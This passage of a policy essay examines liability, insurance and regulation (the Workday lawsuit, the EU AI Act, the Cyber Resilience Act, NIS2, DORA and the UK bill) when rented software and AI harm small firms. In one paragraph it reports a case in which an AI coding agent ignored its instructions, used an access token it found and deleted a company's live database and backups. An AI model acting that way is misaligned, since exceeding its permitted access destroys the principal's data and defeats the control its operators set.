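The June ruling may matter most to vendors. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed. Under California law, an agent is "directly liable" for its own part in regulated employment activities. The applicants' allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters was enough to let the claims proceed, even for people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere.

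The early appeal concerned whether federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that it doesn't, according to HR Dive. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Lin did not think an appeal would bring the case materially closer to its end. Workday could still raise the question later and win.

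Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. The company now calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It also argues that applicants describe the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had turned on a disputed feature, which 112 employers had and nearly 500 hadn't.

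That comparison proves little, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected anyway. A proper test would compare rejection rates by age at employers with and without the feature. The data the applicants obtained from Workday doesn't include ages, and Workday's contracts limit its access to the accounts that hold the employers' records. Keeping customers' accounts separate protects their data, but it also makes it harder to find out whether the software is fair.

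An agent normally acts under the control of the person who hires it, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang notes that Workday could use this to argue that it is an independent contractor, but replies that the right to control is enough, even if employers seldom use it. Chang adds that Workday's customers can still switch features off, override a result, audit the outputs or end the contract. This is a good reply for large employers, but a 15-person agency with the same right to override a ranking may have little idea which rankings are wrong.

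If the applicants eventually win, people harmed by a vendor's AI could recover damages from the vendor, which has far more money than the agency. The agency's contract could not cap their claims because they never agreed to it. A vendor could no longer count on paying only a year's fees, but it might respond by raising prices or asking customers for broader indemnities. Merchants who use OpenAI's product feed, for example, already must "indemnify, hold harmless, and defend" the company.

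The employer would still be responsible. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers who represent employers warn them not to assume that liability ends with the vendor, and advise them to review indemnities and audit rights. Strydom adds that an employer will need its own evidence to show that its screening is fair, because Workday's bias tests can stay confidential. The agency could start by recording which AI features it turned on, what criteria it set and why.

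### What cyber insurance asks for

The agency can also buy cyber insurance, which typically covers investigation costs, legal help, claims from people whose data leaked and some lost income. Insurers usually ask applicants whether they use MFA, keep backups, install updates and train their staff.

A firm that gives its insurer a wrong answer about its security controls can lose its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

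The agency can check its own login page before it answers a question about MFA, but it is much less able to verify controls it inherits. Policies that cover data recovery commonly require backups to be isolated from the main system, so that one attack can't destroy both. An office manager who ticks "yes" to isolated backups may be repeating a claim from the vendor's website, and would do better to attach the vendor's written answer to the form.

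Insurers also worry that one failure could hit many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 of the database vendor's customers and charges each $1,500 a year. It collects $3 million a year, but a breach that costs every customer $120,000 would produce $240 million in claims, or 80 years of premiums. Policies therefore often set a lower limit for losses that begin at a supplier. The agency should check its policy for that limit, since it may apply to most of the agency's software.

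The vendor's liability cap also affects premiums. An insurer that pays a claim can usually pursue whoever caused the loss, a process called *subrogation*, but it takes over only the rights its policyholder had. After paying the agency $120,000, the insurer could therefore recover at most $6,000 from the vendor.

### Exclusions for AI

Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and the insurer and the policyholder can't be sure what it includes until somebody makes a claim.

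Some insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. In 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, announced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies cover injuries to visitors and some advertising claims, among other things, and are separate from cyber insurance. With such an exclusion, a policy could no longer cover an agency whose AI-written advert defamed a competitor.

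Other insurers are selling cover made for AI. In February 2026 Mosaic and Munich Re announced insurance for AI vendors, and in December 2025 Coalition added help with deepfakes to its cyber policies. Insuring the vendor could help the agency indirectly by ensuring that a small AI company can pay what it owes, though it wouldn't raise the liability cap in the agency's contract. The deepfake cover applies when a criminal imitates the owner's voice, but not when the agency's own assistant makes a mistake.

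### Proving what the AI did

Even a policy that covers AI mistakes may not pay if the agency can't show what happened. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, propose a framework called CER for judging whether a firm has really passed an AI risk to an insurer. It scores three things from 0 to 3:

- **Control boundary (C).** Did software limit what the AI could do? A written instruction alone scores 0.
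- **Evidence (E).** Can an outsider work out from saved records what the AI did and how it caused the loss?
- **Insurance response (R).** Does the firm have a policy that covers this kind of loss?

Leung and colleagues treat the risk as properly transferred only if a firm scores at least 2 on each measure. They don't average the scores, because excellent insurance can't make up for missing records.

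Leung and colleagues use the example of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to its founder, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent had instructions to leave the live system alone, but it found an access token that let it delete the data anyway. Leung and colleagues give PocketOS 0 for control, 2 for evidence and 1 for insurance. They give Air Canada 1 on each, partly because the public decision doesn't indicate that the airline produced records of how its chatbot reached its answer.

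Suppose a staffing agency's AI assistant emails a hospital that a nurse has a qualification she doesn't have, and the hospital claims $40,000 for the cost of replacing her. The agency would score 0 for control if it had only told the assistant not to email clients without approval, and higher if the software required a recruiter's approval before sending. But the agency might have only the email, with no record of the CV text the assistant read, the model version or the vendor's hidden instructions. Its evidence score would then probably be 0 or 1, and an insurer could reasonably ask whether the mistake came from the assistant, the CV or the recruiter who approved the message.

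Leung and colleagues accept that a firm using AI inside rented software "cannot realistically retain" all these records, because the SaaS vendor holds them. The firm's control score then depends mainly on what it bought and how it set the product up, including user roles, retention periods and the activity log. Its evidence score depends on what the vendor lets it see and export. The contract should require the vendor to keep any records that only the vendor holds and to hand them over after an incident. Without such a term, the firm loses points for control as well.

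That advice is hard to follow when the contract is a standard form. The vendor also has little reason to volunteer records that might help an insurer sue it, although the $6,000 cap makes such a lawsuit less of a threat.

The framework is new, and Leung and colleagues haven't tested it against a large set of real claims. They also point out that if insurers start rewarding high scores, firms may keep only the records that make them look good. An outside check would help, but it would bring back the cost of an audit.

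In the meantime, the agency can turn on the assistant's activity log and export a copy every month, if its subscription allows. It should also ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers mistakes by AI inside rented software and how long to keep the logs. The logs will contain candidates' personal details, so keeping them indefinitely would create another risk.

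## Laws and rules that could assign accountability

A vendor's contract with the recruitment agency can cap what the vendor owes the agency, but it can't cancel the vendor's statutory duties. Several recent laws create such duties, and they differ mainly in who must meet them.

Suppose the agency is in Manchester and places some of its nurses with hospitals in Dublin, so both UK and EU rules can affect it. The table gives each law's status in early December 2026. The last column applies the three questions for inherited controls: (1) does the control work without the firm doing anything, (2) can anyone independent of the vendor see it fail, and (3) does the vendor bear a loss when it fails?

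| Law | Who bears the main duty | Status | Question it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that make AI systems, with lighter duties for firms that use them | In force, but most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | 2 |
| Colorado's AI law of 2024 | Makers and users of AI systems | Legislators postponed it in 2025 to allow time for changes | 2, weakly |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products | Reporting rules since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | 1 |
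| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | 3 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Medium and large IT providers, among others | Still in Parliament | 2 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud services | In force through national laws, some of them late | 2 |
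| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their most important technology suppliers | In application since January 2025 | 2 |

Most of these laws also carry fines. A fine gives the vendor something to lose, but the money goes to the state and the agency still has to pay for its own losses.

### Duties on firms that use AI

The EU AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it at work. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act can also cover a UK firm if people in the EU use the system's output, so it would probably apply if the agency sent its assessment of a nurse to Dublin.

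The Act exempts some systems from its heavy duties if they do only narrow or preparatory work and do not profile people. The exemption should therefore cover software that tidies the formatting of CVs, but not software that scores nurses for a vacancy. A tool that summarises CVs is harder to classify. The vendor makes the initial decision about whether its tool is exempt, and must record its reasons if it claims the exemption.

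If the assistant is high-risk, its provider must manage risks, keep technical records, build in activity logs and make human supervision possible. The provider must also state the assistant's accuracy in the instructions. This would help the agency, which currently has no right to know how often the assistant gets a CV wrong.

The agency would have to follow the instructions and give a trained person the authority to oversee the system. It would also have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell candidates that AI helps make decisions about them. A firm of 15 people can do most of this. The training may be the hardest part, because a recruiter has to understand the assistant well enough to know when to overrule it.

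Providers of recruitment software normally assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the product before it goes on sale. National authorities can demand a provider's records and investigate, so an independent check could find a failure, but that will depend on how many products the authorities have time to examine.

For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a small firm faces whichever is lower. An agency with turnover of €1.5 million could pay at most €45,000. Small providers also get simpler paperwork.

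A small firm can accidentally lose this protection by becoming a provider. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways this can happen: putting its own brand on somebody else's system, substantially modifying it, or repurposing it for a high-risk use. If the agency used a general-purpose chatbot to rank nurses for a vacancy, it could have the same duties as a company that builds recruitment software.

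That would be expensive for the agency. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission estimates the extra compliance cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. A vendor with 10,000 customers could recover the higher figure by charging each customer about €4, but the agency would have to pay the full amount itself.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a package of changes moved the date for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament approved the package in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council approved it later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Act's transparency rules still took effect in August 2026, so providers already have to design chatbots to tell people they are talking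 to a machine.

In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the public policy scholar Philip Haynes writes that the package also simplifies obligations for smaller organisations. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The delay gives the agency 16 more months before it must train an overseer, but during that time it will also lack the accuracy figures that would help the overseer.

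The AI law Colorado passed in 2024 would have required anyone using AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess the system's effects every year. A firm with fewer than 50 full-time employees could have skipped the programme and the assessment if it used the system as the developer intended, didn't train it on the firm's own data, and made the developer's assessment available to the people affected.

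The exemption saves a small firm work it would do badly, but it makes the developer's assessment of its own product the main evidence that the product is fair. The small firm still owes the duty of care. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so neither a rejected candidate nor a firm with a faulty product could sue under it. In 2025 legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to revise the law, so a firm in Colorado should check the current text before relying on these terms.

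### Duties on product makers

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making secure defaults compulsory. From December 2027, companies that sell products with digital elements in the EU must normally ship them with secure settings and let users restore those settings. They must also fix security flaws for free during a support period, usually at least five years. These duties suit small firms well because they apply whether or not the customer knows about them.

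The reporting rules came first, starting on 11 September 2026 (Flack, 2026, *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*). Manufacturers now have to report flaws and incidents sooner and more thoroughly (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

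For the agency, the Act's main gap is rented software. The Act covers products such as routers, operating systems and phone apps. It also covers a remote service if the manufacturer designed it and the product needs it to work. It generally doesn't cover a database that staff open in a web browser. The vendor's phone app and the servers it relies on could therefore have to meet the Act's rules, while the website that the agency uses all day does not.

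The new Product Liability Directive covers AI and software, including software that runs in the cloud. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability.

That is far better than a contract that caps damages at a year's fees, but the agency can't use it. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, and the loss of property or data that they don't use purely for work. If defective software wrongly told a hospital that a nurse could operate a ventilator and a patient was injured, the patient might have a claim against the software's maker. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or privacy violations,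 so the agency couldn't recover its lost fee, and candidates couldn't claim just because their passport scans had leaked.

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, and older products stay under the old rules. People will probably argue about when software that changes every week reached the market, although a substantial change can make it a new product. The UK isn't bound by the directive. The directive will probably affect the agency mainly through vendors, which will test their products more carefully because an injured person could sue them.

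### Duties on companies that run services

Rules for service providers cover some of what product rules leave out. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing security regulations to managed service providers. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) defines the service as ongoing management of a customer's IT systems by a company with access to them. This includes technical support, monitoring, backups and management of a customer's cloud services. The definition excludes companies that install a system and have no further role, and companies that only sell software as a product.

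A covered provider would have to register with the Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator, and take "appropriate and proportionate" steps to protect the systems its service relies on. Later regulations will specify those steps. Mayer Brown's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill introduced to Parliament* (2025) puts the maximum fine for serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

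The provider would send the regulator a first report within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a full report within 72 hours. It would then identify and notify the customers the incident was likely to harm, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). An incident that could do harm, such as a thief copying the candidate list, would count even if it hadn't yet interrupted the service. A notice on the fourth day would be too late to stop a 90-minute attack like the one through ScreenConnect, but the agency could still change its passwords and warn its candidates.

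The Bill exempts small and micro providers, so the agency's local IT company, with a dozen staff, would have none of these duties unless a regulator designated it as a critical supplier. That is unlikely for a company that serves recruiters and florists. If it resells night-time monitoring from a bigger company, the Bill would cover the bigger company.

The minister who opened the Lords debate in July 2026 defended the threshold, according to the Westminster Brief transcript. The minister said that medium and large firms make up fewer than one in ten managed providers but earn about 97.6% of the revenue, so the Bill would protect "almost all" customers.

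Providers' share of revenue doesn't show their share of clients, because a bank may pay its provider hundreds of times as much as a florist does. Covered providers earn 97.6% of revenue and exempt providers earn 2.4%. If the average client of a covered provider pays 40 times as much as the average client of an exempt one, the two groups have about the same number of clients (97.6 ÷ 40 is roughly 2.4). At 20 times as much, exempt providers would have a third of all clients. The minister's figures don't include the actual ratio, but exempt providers' clients are likely to be mostly small.

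The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* isn't law yet. According to its page on the UK Parliament website, the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and a Lords committee examined it in September. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take the Bill up again on 7 December. Even after it passes, the duties on managed providers won't apply until further regulations are made, and providers will then have three months to register.

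Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that a Lords committee found the Bill's security standards inadequate and asked ministers to widen the Bill's scope and make sure regulators can afford to enforce it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment the government has added, dated 19 October, to help it learn how AI security incidents happen. The amendment again leaves the details to later regulations.

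An amendment in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) would have limited how many customers within a sector a covered provider could serve, to address the danger that one failure could hit a thousand firms at once. A limit would make the worst incident smaller, but it would also force some firms to leave a competent provider. Small clients would probably go first because they pay the least, and many would end up with providers that the Bill exempts.

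The EU already has a similar law, NIS2. It covers cloud companies, managed service providers and managed security providers, generally from medium size upwards. Cloud services can include SaaS, so a medium-sized database vendor would normally be covered. These companies must manage security risks, report serious incidents first within 24 hours and again within 72, and tell customers about incidents that are likely to disrupt their service. The most important companies face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. According to Mayer Brown, not every member state had put NIS2 into national law by November 2025. A customer's protection can therefore depend on where its vendor is based.

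NIS2 also makes covered organisations, including hospitals, check the security of their suppliers. A hospital in Dublin may therefore send the agency a long questionnaire about its database and AI assistant. The agency would have to answer mainly from its vendors' websites, so the requirement would add to a small firm's paperwork and produce very little new evidence.

### Direct supervision of critical suppliers

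DORA gives financial firms audit rights against their technology suppliers and lets public authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisors named 19 critical suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

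Supervisors have less power over a supplier that cooperates but then ignores a recommendation. They can publish the refusal, and national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service. The threat of losing all its banking customers is serious for a cloud company, but only if the company believes the authorities would carry it out.

As with audits by large customers, small firms outside finance may benefit from any repairs to the parts of a service they share with banks. But financial supervisors have no reason to ask whether the job board exposes candidates' phone numbers, and the agency can't read the inspectors' findings.

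This form of supervision is still probably the best answer that any of these laws gives to the second question. The inspectors have technical staff and legal powers, and they don't depend on the supplier to hire them. Suppliers pay fees towards the cost, which is tiny per customer. Extending the system to a few of the largest business software vendors would help small firms more than another audit right they can't use.

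### The case for leaving deployers responsible

Some people oppose moving duties to vendors. When introducing the UK Bill, the minister argued for regulating only some companies on the grounds that businesses "know their customers and their suppliers" and are best placed to protect themselves. The agency knows its customers well, but most of what it knows about its suppliers comes from their marketing material.

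*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers a more detailed defence. It draws on experts who answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. They rated how responsible each type of organisation was for 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5, taking into account what it ought to do, what it can do and how much it contributes to the harm. In each round after the first, they saw one another's ratings and anonymous reasons and could revise their answers.

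The expert mentioned earlier, who would hold deployers mainly responsible for privacy, pointed out that deployers also decide what to log and how long to keep it, remove personal details from prompts, encrypt the data and keep each tenant's search index separate. Another expert similarly argued that security weaknesses lie in the complete system and not just in the model, so it is "wrong-headed" to put the responsibility on model developers.

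These are good arguments against blaming the model developer for everything. But the study's definition of a deployer includes any organisation that builds AI into a product for its customers, and the vendor of the CV assistant fits this definition. The vendor chose the model, designed the search index and set up the logs, while the agency did none of this and may not know the index exists. In this case, the privacy argument supports making the vendor responsible for most of the work. The agency would remain responsible for the decisions it controls, such as whether to upload passport scans.

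For nearly all of the 24 risks, the panel as a whole assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, rather than to deployers. It typically rated their responsibility 4 or 5. Users and the people affected by AI were the most exposed to harm and usually received 2 or 3 for responsibility. One expert considered cloud platforms "highly responsible" because many developers just switch on a platform's bias detection and trust that it works.

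Expert ratings can't settle who ought to be liable, since the question is partly moral. The researchers also asked about responsibility in general, without separating who could act from who should. Most of the 24 risks have little to do with a recruitment agency, and the researchers didn't ask the experts about small firms separately. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a large company that deploys AI, funded the study and reviewed its design but didn't influence the analysis.

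The study warns of an *accountability sink*, where so many organisations share a responsibility that none of them acts on it. It concludes that developers and governments should keep the main responsibility, while other organisations add further layers of protection. For a rented AI assistant, that suggests giving the agency a short list of jobs and naming a company responsible for each of the others.

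### Six proposals

Existing laws leave three gaps for small firms. Most don't make rented software safe from the start, they often exempt the small providers that small firms use, and they rarely give a business compensation. Six possible rules could fill some of these gaps.

| Proposal | What the agency would gain | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory secure defaults | Protection with no work | 1 | Old programs may stop working |
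| Automatic warnings of risky settings | A chance to fix its own mistakes | 1, in part | False alarms |
| Notice to every affected customer | Time to limit the damage | 2 | Arrives after the failure |
| Shared independent audits | Evidence it could never afford alone | 2 | Can miss how one customer set things up |
| Liability the vendor can't waive | Compensation, and a more careful vendor | 3 | The vendor may be unable to pay |
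| Safe harbour for recommended settings | Less to fear from lawsuits | None | The people harmed may get nothing |

**Compulsory secure defaults** have the best evidence, since making MFA the default raised its use far more than making it free. The simplest reform would extend the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on secure settings to business software used in a browser. A regulator could let customers turn a protection off if the vendor shows a clear warning and offers a replacement. It should also give existing customers with complicated systems a longer deadline.

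Automatic warnings suit settings that no vendor can choose safely for every customer, such as who can see a folder. The vendor would have to check for dangerous combinations of settings and tell the customer. To discourage alerts that nobody reads, a regulator could ask each vendor how many customers had a dangerous setting and how many fixed it within a month of the warning. If only 5% fixed it, the warning would be ineffective, and the regulator could require the vendor to block the setting until the customer confirms it.

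**Incident notices** already have some legal basis. Under both UK and EU data protection law, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach "without undue delay". The database vendor must therefore warn the agency if candidates' records leak, whatever the agency's size. The new laws add fixed deadlines for notifying regulators and cover incidents that don't involve personal data.

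Delays that add up along the chain of suppliers are a bigger problem. If an AI company takes four days to tell the software vendor about a breach and the vendor takes another four to tell the agency, each may have met its own duty even though the candidates waited more than a week. A better rule would set a single deadline, counted from when the first company discovers the breach, and require every company in the chain to pass on the notice within a day.

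Customers also have to believe the notice. Business Quarter reports that 46% of UK adults in a survey commissioned by Exclaimer had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer sells business email tools, so it benefits from this worry. But a real notice telling the office manager to change a password looks very much like a fake one. Vendors could show the same notice inside the product after staff log in.

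Shared audits would work best if a regulator assigned the auditor and the vendor paid through a fixed levy. An annual levy of £10 per customer would raise £50,000 from a vendor with 5,000 customers. The auditor could publish a two-page summary for customers and send the technical details to the regulator. Training enough auditors for every vendor would take years, so a government could begin with the vendors that hold the most sensitive records for the largest number of small firms.

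**Liability that can't be waived** would make vendors pay for failures in parts of the system that only they control. This liability could be capped. In the earlier example, a vendor has 10,000 customers, a 1% yearly risk of a breach and a $2 million repair that would remove the risk. The repair would pay for itself if the vendor owed each customer at least $20,000 after a breach, because 10,000 × $20,000 × 1% is $2 million. That $20,000 is 40 months of fees, compared with the usual cap of 12. If the vendor passed on the whole cost of the repair, each customer would pay $200 more a year, or about 3%.

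Even this lower liability would be $200 million after a breach, more than three times the vendor's yearly revenue from these customers, so the rule would also have to require the vendor to carry insurance. The insurer would then have its own reasons to check the vendor's security.

Some countries already limit unfair contracts between businesses. In the UK, a court can refuse to enforce a liability cap in a company's standard terms if it finds the cap unreasonable, but the agency would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out. Since November 2023, Australian courts have been able to fine companies for unfair standard terms in contracts with small businesses, which include those with fewer than 100 employees. A regulator can bring the case, so the small firm doesn't have to. A fixed minimum would be clearer than either approach, because a vendor would know what it owed before anything went wrong.

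**A safe harbour** would protect a small firm from some lawsuits or fines if it had kept the recommended settings. A Texas law adopted in 2025 shields businesses with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary damages if they have a suitable security programme. Exemplary damages are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. For firms with fewer than 20 employees, the programme can consist of little more than password rules and staff training, so the 15-person agency could qualify.

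The Texas law still lets victims claim ordinary compensation, which seems right. A broader shield would protect the agency but leave a candidate whose identity was stolen with nobody to claim from, so it would be fair only if the vendor were liable. Letting vendors write the recommendations is also risky, because a vendor could recommend 80 settings and then blame every breach on the one that a customer missed. A public body should write the list and keep it to perhaps ten items that an office manager can check.

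Cyber Essentials, the UK certificate, could serve as that list. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, the minister told peers that organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Organisations that apply for a security certificate are probably more careful already, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the certificate. The figure also doesn't show how well Cyber Essentials protects a firm when its vendor fails.

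If a government could adopt only two of the six, secure defaults and a minimum level of liability would probably help small firms most. Secure defaults prevent common mistakes, and liability gives vendors a reason to fix problems that outsiders cannot see. The other four are worthwhile, but they depend more on customers reading notices or on regulators having enough staff.

### Higher prices, fewer small vendors and slower updates

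Vendors will pass on at least some of the cost. The UK Bill also lets regulators recover all their costs from the companies they oversee, so customers may pay for the supervision as well. Small firms are price-sensitive, and some may move to a cheaper vendor that ignores the rules or go back to keeping passport scans on an office computer. A duty that adds 3% to a subscription is unlikely to drive many away, but several such duties together could.

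The worry about small vendors is more serious. A compliance cost of €40,400 comes to about €2 per customer for a vendor with 20,000 customers and €202 for one with 200. There is evidence that such differences affect markets. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week of the EU's data protection law taking effect in 2018, websites had cut their use of outside technology companies by 15% for visitors from the EU. The websites were more likely to drop small companies, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Those companies mostly sold advertising and visitor tracking, so the business software market might respond differently.

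Exempting small vendors avoids this problem but leaves their customers, who are often small too, with less protection. The number of staff is a poor guide to how much harm a company can do. A provider with 12 employees may hold administrator passwords for 30 firms, and a software company with eight may store a million CVs. Lawmakers could set the threshold by the number of customers or sensitive records and give small vendors a shorter list of duties. For example, the law could require every vendor to offer MFA, keep tested backups and report breaches, but require only larger ones to pay for an outside audit.

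Rules can also slow improvement. Under the AI Act, a provider that substantially changes a high-risk system must assess it again. A vendor might then save its changes for one large release a year, and customers would wait longer for a better model. Some delay can be useful for AI, because a newer model can raise fewer false alarms and still miss more harmful messages. Security repairs are more urgent because attackers can start using a published flaw within hours, so a rule should let vendors release these repairs immediately and complete the paperwork afterwards.

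Detailed technical rules also become outdated. If a 2018 law had required login codes by text message, it would now require a method that protects customers less well than passkeys do. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring a result in law, such as that a stolen password alone must not open an account, and leaving the method to standards that a regulator can update.
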